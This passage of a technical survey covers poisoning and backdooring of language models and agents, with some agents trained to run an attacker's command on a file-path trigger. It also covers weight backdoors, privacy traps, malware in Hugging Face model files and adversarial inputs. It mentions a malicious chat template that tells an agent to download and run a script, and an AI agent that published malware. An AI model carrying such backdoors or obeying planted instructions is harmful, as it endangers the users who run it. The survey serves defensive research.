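With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent ran the command for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the computers of a company the attacker wants to reach, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in material that the agent read, it ran the command for 10.5% of requests. Both figures count a request as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This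 measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If attempts were independent and all requests alike, an agent that ran the command in 8% of attempts would score 93%.

The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single further run, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, and the agent ran the command for only 1.4% of requests. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A complicated action therefore seems to require much more poison than a simple one, though the two studies also differ in how they trained the models and measured success. An attacker would need nearly 400 million attempts to get 500,000 documents into a dataset, at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues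 estimated for comments on randomly chosen pages.

Theory has not yet explained why the number stays nearly constant. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's ordinary output instead. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, for different poisoned shares ε, and found that it roughly followed

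$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If training ended at a smooth minimum of the loss, a small share ε of poisoned data would move the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the exponent a would be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that such exponents can arise when rare examples contain much of the useful information, because a training method that limits the influence of extreme examples to keep out poison also loses some of that information.

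A good backdoor hardly changes ordinary output, so this law is little help in estimating how many poisoned documents one requires. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses triggers in a mathematical model much simpler than a neural network. In that model, a larger share of poisoned data strengthens the response to a faint trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

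Later training, such as fine-tuning, might remove a backdoor without anyone knowing it was there. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, and 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. But those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted may not have such examples.

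Hu and colleagues' agents are a harder test because their later training was clean and more like a real developer's. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so standard tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. After all the training, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

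The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software repair, as though it were a fact about how systems behave. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the success rate with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but leaves a belief intact unless the training happens to correct it.

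That explanation would also fit the failure of the backdoor for harmful requests in the 2024 experiments, because safety training directly teaches a model to refuse such requests. However, it is untested, and Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived even though they planted it with sample conversations. The stage at which a backdoor is planted may also matter. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning but had almost no effect on the one that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining.

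### Planting false beliefs

Poisoning can work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues also planted chats containing false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, or a consistent preference for one brand of printer. For each of 100 comparisons, they used 40 questions for training and 10 for testing. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the false or biased answer a higher probability than the alternative. After fine-tuning and DPO, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answers more often than clean models did. A company could use such an attack to promote its products to anyone who asks the model about them.

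Graf and colleagues found a much weaker lasting effect. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included short comments favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. A clean model of the largest size preferred the promoted company in 52.5% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised that to 71.5%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned models were only 2 to 3 percentage points above a clean model.

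At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The agents' backdoors, by contrast, grew stronger with model size. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The training data may contain enough clean text about two well-known companies to weaken a poisoned preference between them, but nothing that counteracts an invented rule about a file path. If so, false claims about obscure subjects would be the most likely to last, but Graf and colleagues did not test any.

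Both studies measured which of two prepared answers a model assigned a higher probability to. The results show that the model changed, but not how often a user would receive the false claim in an ordinary conversation.

### Filters and provenance

Developers already filter web text to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. In the comment experiment, the filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The filters were mostly removing poor pages, and the planted comments had little effect on which pages they rejected. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

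Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison that creates gibberish and instruction-repeating backdoors, but about two thirds of the planted false claims remained because a faithful rewrite keeps the text's claims.

A filter designed to find poison could do better, and its false alarms would do fairly little harm. If it wrongly discarded 0.1% of the clean documents in a dataset of 260 million, the developer would lose about 260,000 and barely notice, although Zhang and colleagues warn that broad filters can remove writing by and about marginalised groups. Missed poison is the harder problem. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents lets 250 through if the attacker plants 25,000. The attacker must therefore plant 100 times as many documents to get the same number through, which may be enough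 to stop a complicated backdoor but perhaps not a simple one.

Attackers can also make poisoned data hard to recognise. Carlini and Terzis point out that adding slight noise to an image or changing a few words in its caption defeats a search for exact duplicates. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of every document and used file paths that look ordinary. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in the training data, so a search for the prompt would find nothing.

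Provenance checks look at where a text came from instead of what it contains. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. They did not test how much poison these measures would stop or how much useful text would be lost. Carlini and colleagues raise the idea of accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude most rare material. Hashes remain the best-supported measure, but they only guarantee that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it, so they can't detect poison that was already there.

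Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than relying on clean data. An agent with limited permissions, or one that needs a person's approval for risky commands, can do less damage even if it has a backdoor. Such checks don't help against false beliefs, because the harm comes from the model's ordinary answers.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, in different amounts, and test which ones remain in the finished model. That would measure the risk at the scale of the leading models, which outside researchers can't afford to train.

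## Backdoors in shared pretrained weights

An attacker who publishes a model, or an altered copy of someone else's, can insert a backdoor directly into the weights without having to get past data filters. But other people then fine-tune the model on data the attacker never sees, which could erase the backdoor.

### Surviving fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built backdoors into BERT that survived fine-tuning for a kind of task known to the attacker, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mb". These seldom appear in a user's own data, so fine-tuning does little to directly change how the model responds to them.

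It can still damage the backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with everything else. Let g_P be the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_F the gradient of the user's fine-tuning loss. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by about −η g_P·g_F. If g_P = (1, 0), g_F = (−2, 1) and η = 0.1, the product of the gradients is −2 and the backdoor's loss rises by 0.2. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the weights θ to minimise

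$$\mathcal L_P(\theta)+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-g_P\cdot g_F\big)$$

The second term penalises weights at which fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. The attacker estimates g_F from a public dataset for a similar task. Before this training, the attacker replaces each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the desired label, such as "great" and "amazing".

When the attacker had the user's own dataset, the full attack made BERT label every negative test sentence positive if it contained a trigger. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. When the attacker had only reviews from another website, plain training on poisoned examples flipped 14.5% of sentences and cut accuracy to 83.1%, but adding the penalty raised these figures to 99.8% and 92.7%. Company names such as Nvidia and Airbnb also worked as triggers, so a company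 could make a model rate negative sentences that mention it as positive. The full attack was less effective on spam detection, where each test item was a chain of several e-mails. Even with 30 triggers per item, it got only 57.8% of spam past the filter, perhaps because spam contains so many other signs that it is spam.

### Backdoors for unknown tasks

An attacker who doesn't know what users will do with a model can damage its general understanding of language. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, continued BERT's gap-filling training on Wikipedia sentences, some with a trigger inserted and the correct answer replaced by a random word. They then fine-tuned the model for ten tasks. On ordinary inputs, most scores were within about 1% of a clean model's, and the worst fell from 65.7 to 60.7. With a trigger, accuracy on positive and negative sentences dropped from 92% to 51%, about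 the same as tossing a coin. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the model missed every matching pair. (Replacing the answers with their opposites didn't work, probably because "hot" and "cold" fit the same gaps.)

BadPre makes a model fail but doesn't let the attacker choose its answer, according to *UOR* (2023). Another attack, NeuBA, gives the attacker more control by tying each of several triggers to its own preset embedding. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the attacker can't know in advance which label a downstream model will give each embedding, but can try the triggers one by one until one produces the desired label.

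For images, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, did choose the label. The attacker needs a photograph r of the desired kind, such as a truck, and a set D of any unlabelled images. Starting from a clean encoder f, training produces a backdoored encoder f′ that minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\,s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

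where s is cosine similarity and x ⊕ e is image x with the trigger e, a white square in the corner. The first term moves every triggered image to the truck's embedding. The second keeps the truck's embedding where it was, so that a downstream classifier still recognises it as a truck, and the third does the same for ordinary images so that users notice nothing. With both λ set to 1, a perfect backdoor would score −3.

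| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 76.1% | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | Traffic signs | 76.5% | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| CLIP, with a trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.4% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| CLIP, comparing with captions | Everyday objects | 94.6% | 92.8% | 99.96% |

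For CLIP, the attackers used CIFAR-10 as D, so they didn't need OpenAI's training data. The choice of photograph mattered much more. With three different truck photographs, the attack succeeded 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2% of the time. The last two rates were low because the downstream classifier didn't classify those photographs as trucks. When the attackers used all three together, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time.

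These figures are higher than Kurita and colleagues' results on spam, but the test was also easier. Users trained a new classifier on top of the encoder without changing the encoder's weights, so the backdoor did not have to survive fine-tuning.

### Weights that leak the user's data

A privacy backdoor exposes the data on which somebody fine-tunes the model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered weights so that the model stores individual training examples during fine-tuning. Their "data trap" is a single unit of the network, with output

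$$h=\max(0,\ w\cdot x+b)$$

The attacker sets w and b so that h is positive for only a small fraction of inputs. When an input x makes h positive, the gradient for w is g·x and the gradient for b is g, where g measures how strongly the loss depends on h. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x.

Suppose x = (0.2, 0.7), g = 50 and the learning rate is 0.01. The update lowers w by (0.1, 0.35) and b by 0.5. An attacker who later sees the weights can subtract them from the original values and divide the change in w by the change in b, which gives (0.2, 0.7) again. The same update also lowers the unit's output for all later inputs. If g is large enough, the unit never activates again, so nothing overwrites the stored example.

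To make g large, the attacker amplifies the trap's signal until it overwhelms the rest of the model. The model then makes an essentially random guess, which is nearly always wrong, so training makes a large correction. When the guess is right, which happens about 1% of the time with 100 possible labels, the trap stays open and ruins what it has stored. BERT handles a sentence as separate tokens, so Feng and Tramèr built a trap for each position. They made all the traps respond to the same average over the sentence, because otherwise the traps would collect single words from many sentences.

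Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from BERT and from an image model. The images were grey but recognisable, and some questions were recovered word for word, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" However, the attack assumes that the user fine-tunes all the weights and that the attacker can see the resulting weights, for instance because the user publishes them. The traps also take up part of the model and reduce its accuracy, and Feng and Tramèr reported only runs in which the model stayed useful. With black-box access, they could still tell with certainty whether a chosen item was in the training data, but they reconstructed whole images only from a small, simple network.

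Many developers who train with differential privacy accept a weak guarantee, such as ε = 8, because known attacks reveal far less than it permits. But Feng and Tramèr built a backdoor that concentrates the target item's gradient on one unit, which is the worst case allowed for in DP-SGD's privacy proof, and the measured leakage came close to the theoretical maximum. Anyone who starts from an untrusted model should therefore assume that leakage can reach that maximum and choose a small ε.

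Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, need only black-box access, but the attacker must already have the items to test for. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}\ \pm\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}}$$

where the two losses are averages over ordinary data and over the target items. For CLIP the sign is minus, so the model becomes unusually bad at the targets, and fine-tuning repairs only those in the user's data. Language models resist being made that bad, so for them the sign is plus. The model memorises all the targets beforehand, and fine-tuning reinforces those in the user's data while the rest fade. Either way the gap between members and non-members grows. The table gives the true positive rate of membership inference at a 1% false positive rate.

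| Model the user starts from | Items to detect | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | Personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned with LoRA | Personal details | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| ClinicalBERT | Invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |

If one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 47% of those the attacker identified as members of the altered GPT-Neo's training data would be correct, compared with 5% for the ordinary model. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, since each set of personal details appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. But the true positive rate was still 66% for personal details of the same kind that the attacker had not trained on.

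### Malicious files and false names

Most people get shared models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload one. Attackers can also exploit stolen developer accounts or flaws in the site's upload checks, according to *Models Are Codes* (2024). The documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 described here used the files around the weights and didn't depend on tampered weights.

The oldest weakness is pickle, a Python format for saving data, which can carry commands that the computer runs as it loads the file. Hugging Face scans for these with lists of allowed and forbidden commands, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that such lists are never complete. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. They looked like a trial of a new technique, and their files were broken but could still run their commands. According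 to CNCF's *nullifAI*, Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report, and developers improved the scanner.

In May 2026 somebody impersonated OpenAI on Hugging Face by copying the description of its Privacy Filter, a model that masks personal information, into a repository named "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". The repository's loading script downloaded a program that steals passwords from Windows computers, as the security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and showed over 240,000 downloads, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. An earlier version of HiddenLayer's report called the download count "likely artificially inflated", and automated accounts supplied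 most of the likes. The number of victims is therefore unknown, but the case shows that popularity on the site is poor evidence of safety.

A later attacker, an AI agent, published a fake Llama model on 24 November 2026. The model's settings file pointed to a credential-stealing program that runs if the user loads the model with the option "trust_remote_code". According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent first stole its own password and access key and posted them online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog, which discovered them, found no real victims.

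Two days later, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models at home, with 2,428 downloads in total. One person can download a model more than once, so there may be fewer victims than the title claims. Two of the models had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. The attacker later changed the models' chat template, the small script that formats each conversation, so that their replies told users to run a command that unpacked the program. Another attacker's template worked like a backdoor but left the weights unchanged. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false instruction telling an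 agent to download and run a script.

The safetensors format prevents some attacks because it holds only numbers and its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. It doesn't stop a malicious template or loading script in a separate file. A backdoor in the weights passes every check of this kind because it consists only of numbers.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

To detect backdoors, Kurita and colleagues proposed inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words that flip many of the model's predicted labels. Their own triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity models, but less so in the spam model, where the attack was weaker. The method misses triggers that only work as a combination of words.

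Neural Cleanse, an older method for classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would push any input to a given label, and treats a label as suspicious if that change is unusually small. It flags models that score above 2, but three classifiers built on BadEncoder's encoders scored 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25. Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples, and it was right 50% of the time on classifiers and 52% on encoders. The trigger in Chen and colleagues' BadPre leads to no particular label, so there is no target label for Neural Cleanse to search for. ONION, a filter that removes words that make a sentence less natural, caught single BadPre triggers. Most sentences with two triggers side by side got past it, because removing one still left the other.

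Newer scanners do better on language models. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" makes a suspect model generate text without a prompt, which may cause it to repeat some of its poisoned training examples, and reconstructs the trigger from them. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would mean some 33,000 false alarms if every model on Hugging Face were scanned.

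The method also works only if the poison appears in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about fiction rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with that of a matched model made that output stand out, but the output would not have triggered the backdoor.

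Other scanners examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a scoring rule in advance and tested it on new backdoors in two small language models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the highest-ranked token in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. An attacker can defeat the rule by training the model to evade it. In all eight models trained that way, something else had a higher overall score than the trigger, although the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the scanner examined.

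Methods that learn from examples also require a collection of known backdoors, which may not resemble the next one a defender encounters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that one of these methods, TRACE, reached an average AUC of only 0.72 even with such a collection. That is high enough to help decide which models to examine first, but too low to determine whether a particular model has a backdoor.

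Trigger scanners are also unsuited to privacy backdoors, which take effect during the user's own training and need no trigger phrase. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish hashes of their model files, which would let users detect altered copies of a well-known model. Hashes don't protect users if the original publisher is the attacker.

### Removing it

Changing the fine-tuning settings weakens some backdoors. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches, the success rate of their strongest attack on film reviews fell from 100% to 63.1%, and accuracy on clean sentences fell from 92.3% to 90.7%. The attack still worked most of the time, so changing these settings is not a reliable defense.

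Pruning deletes units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses them. Kurita and colleagues note that pruning and further training are both unreliable and can reduce accuracy. For privacy backdoors, storing each weight in 4 bits after fine-tuning cut the attack's true positive rate on GPT-Neo from 87.4% to 15.0%. That is still three times the rate for an ordinary model, and the lower precision made GPT-Neo noticeably worse at predicting text.

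The most promising repair is targeted latent adversarial training. It disturbs the model's internal activations in ways that bring out harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested. But the defender must know what kind of behaviour to bring out, and may not think to include a backdoor that only changes a label or praises a company.

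## Adversarial inputs and inputs that waste computation

An attacker who can't change the training data or the weights can still choose what to send to the model. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the model gets wrong. It exploits errors left by ordinary training, so unlike a backdoor trigger, it needs no preparation during training. Other inputs are designed to make the model take far longer to answer. Surveys of chat models, such as *Safety at Scale* by Ma, Gao and colleagues, also include jailbreaks and prompt injection among these attacks.

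### Altering pixels and altering words

For an image x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies

$$F(x+\delta)\neq y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where F is the model and the condition means that no colour value changes by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and each may change by at most 8, which is hard to see.

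Colour values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate whether raising or lowering each one would increase the model's loss. The standard method moves every value one level in that direction, recalculates, and repeats, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. With a limit of 8 levels, a value of 100 might go to 101, then 102, and stop at 108.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. Moving each value by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the score by 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01.

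Nobody can change a word by 3%, and replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attacks on text therefore search through possible replacements and limit the change in meaning:

$$F(X')\neq F(X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X',X)\ge\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the lowest similarity allowed between the altered text X′ and the original. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which needs only black-box access to a model that returns its confidence.

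1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much this affects the model's prediction.
2. Take the most influential word and list up to 50 near-synonyms, keeping those with the same part of speech.
3. Discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.
4. If a remaining word changes the model's answer, use the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise use the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next influential word.

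In one film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed an older network's prediction. The table gives the results for fine-tuned BERT.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
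| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

The last result probably overstates BERT's weakness. When people labelled 100 of those examples, their answers for the original and the altered text agreed only 85% of the time, so some replacements may have changed the correct answer. For instance, if "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", the new sentence no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

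These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that high test accuracy was no evidence of resistance to attack. The attacks also had a practical limit, because BERT still correctly classified 90.2% of the full-length film reviews that had fooled a simpler network. The attacker therefore had to query BERT itself, on average 1,134 times per review.

### One change for many downstream models

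Public image encoders give attackers an easier route. Somebody who downloads an encoder g can prepare a single change δ that misleads classifiers built on it, without knowing what those classifiers do. For an unknown classifier f, the aim is

$$f(g(x+\delta))\neq f(g(x))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

for as many images x as possible. The attacker can't calculate the classifier's loss, but the classifier receives only embeddings. If δ moves an image's embedding far enough, the image will probably end up with a different label wherever the classifier draws its boundaries.

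Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network to produce such a change. The change alters the fine texture of the images and moves their embeddings away from their original positions. The embeddings must move far, because fine-tuning shifts the boundaries between classes and can put an image that moved only slightly back in its original class.

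One study tested attacks on encoders that had been trained on ImageNet using 14 methods. The first attack changed each pixel value by at most 10/255. Its average success rate over eight combinations of attacker's data and downstream task ranged from 67% to 83%, depending on how the encoder was trained. The second attack, a visible patch covering 3% of the picture, succeeded 91% to 95% of the time. Both attacks still worked after users fine-tuned all of an encoder's weights. However, the encoders were small, and any wrong label counted as a success.

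*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose the label. Like BadEncoder, the attack matches embeddings to that of a chosen photograph, but it alters each image separately instead of changing the encoder's weights. On small encoders trained with ten methods, average success ranged from 61% to 100% across nine pairings of the attacker's and the user's data. These rates are slightly inflated because they include images that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of the images on CIFAR-10.

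### Transfer from CLIP to other models

In most of those tests, the attacker had the exact encoder the victim used. If the victim's encoder is private, the attacker has to prepare the change on public encoders (surrogates) and hope it transfers.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) created a single perturbation that can be added to many different images to fool many versions of CLIP. They drew on 64 surrogate models and, at each step, trained mostly against those that the perturbation fooled least. They measured success as the relative fall in a model's score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. With the perturbation limited to 12/255 per pixel, the average success rate was 75.6% on nine CLIP encoders outside the surrogate set.

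The number of surrogates mattered much more than how the attack chose among them. The attack's success rate was 48.4% with one surrogate and 69.2% with 16, and it was still 66.9% when the attack chose from the 16 at random. Every new public encoder therefore helps attackers a little, including against models whose weights are private.

Attacks transfer less well when the victim differs more from the surrogates. On four models that answer questions about images or describe them, the same change lowered scores by between 4% and 67%. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), examples made on one CLIP encoder succeeded about 84% of the time on a CLIP encoder with a different design, but only 32% to 50% of the time on ALBEF, another image-and-text model. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested patches on infrared images.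 Those made on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded at least 94% of the time on that encoder, but averaged 31% to 51% across the set of victim encoders.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. They compared the fifth of each image that mattered most to each of three encoders, SigLIP and two versions of CLIP. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was between 0.10 and 0.16, while two randomly chosen fifths would score about 0.11. A change aimed at the parts that matter to one encoder may therefore miss those that matter to another.

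Their attack instead concentrates its changes on the parts of an image that match a written description of the image. When the images were prepared on one CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded against three open models 39% to 55% of the time. With three CLIP surrogates and random alterations during preparation, it succeeded 81.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, without querying either model to prepare the images. These are high rates for commercial models, but the attack only had to make the output wrong, not produce a chosen answer. Its limit of 8/255 is an average over the image, so if the relevant parts covered a quarter of the picture evenly, the formula would allow changes of about 27 levels there, which are easier to see.

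### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly on the worst inputs that an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each training image, the developer first searches for the change δ that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image. A three-step search adds about three forward and three backward passes to every update, which is a lot of computation for a large model.

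Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested adversarial robustness on LLaVA, an open chat model that uses CLIP to process images. The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The caption score measures similarity to captions written by people, and the question score is accuracy in per cent.

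| Image encoder | Captions, normal | Captions, attacked | Questions, normal | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained on images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the chat model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

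Adversarial pretraining gave much more protection than fine-tuning CLIP afterwards, and reduced accuracy less. The loss varied by task, though. On questions that require reading text in a picture, accuracy without an attack fell from 42.9% to 39.0%. Even the best model lost about half its caption score under attack.

Adding adversarial training only to the chat model, on top of ordinary CLIP, lowered the normal caption score to 54.8 and left the attacked score at zero. A company that builds on a public encoder therefore depends heavily on how the encoder's developer trained it. The result also supports Bommasani and colleagues' argument that downstream models can inherit strengths as well as faults.

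Adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of change used in training. Huang and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders remained vulnerable to patches and to changes limited by total size instead of size per pixel. Adversarial training had no effect on Zhou and colleagues' patches.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p greater than one half, no change shorter than

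$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

A radius of 0.32 is small for an image with 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 12.2, so if an attacker changes them all by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of only about a fifth of one level. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details that the model needs, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The system must also run the model on many copies to estimate p, and the guarantee applies to a choice among fixed labels, not to free text.

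Adding noise once takes less computation but guarantees nothing. Malik and colleagues found that it raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about those of adversarially trained models, with little loss on normal images. The improvement held even when the attacker prepared for random noise, but not against attackers who fully knew the defence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, noise reduced the classifiers' accuracy and hardly weakened the attacks. The attacks may have remained effective because a change designed to work on every image is less fragile than one fitted to a single image.

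### Inputs that waste computation

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs that make a neural network use more energy or time. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises its results as roughly a 30-fold increase for language models under white-box attack. In a black-box test, one input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Shumailov and colleagues give a slowdown of "over 100 times" for language systems in a summary quoted in *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* on Schneier on Security.

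Such multiples mean little without a fair comparison. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, define an amplification factor:

$$AF=\frac{M(x^{\text{adv}})}{\text{median of } M \text{ over matched ordinary inputs}}$$

The measure M can be time, energy or the number of tokens generated. The ordinary inputs used for comparison must resemble the attack in task and size and run on the same model and hardware. If three matched prompts produce 180, 200 and 260 tokens and the attack produces 3,000, the factor is 15, which is 3,000 divided by the median of 200. A factor for one measure doesn't carry over to another. One attack on an object detector multiplied the number of candidate objects by about 188 but the processing time by only 2.7.

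Language models are exposed because their own output determines how long they run. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are more exposed still, and Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking prompt that led to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) expresses the cost of a request as

$$C=\kappa\,(L_{\text{in}}+L_{\text{reasoning}}+L_{\text{out}})$$

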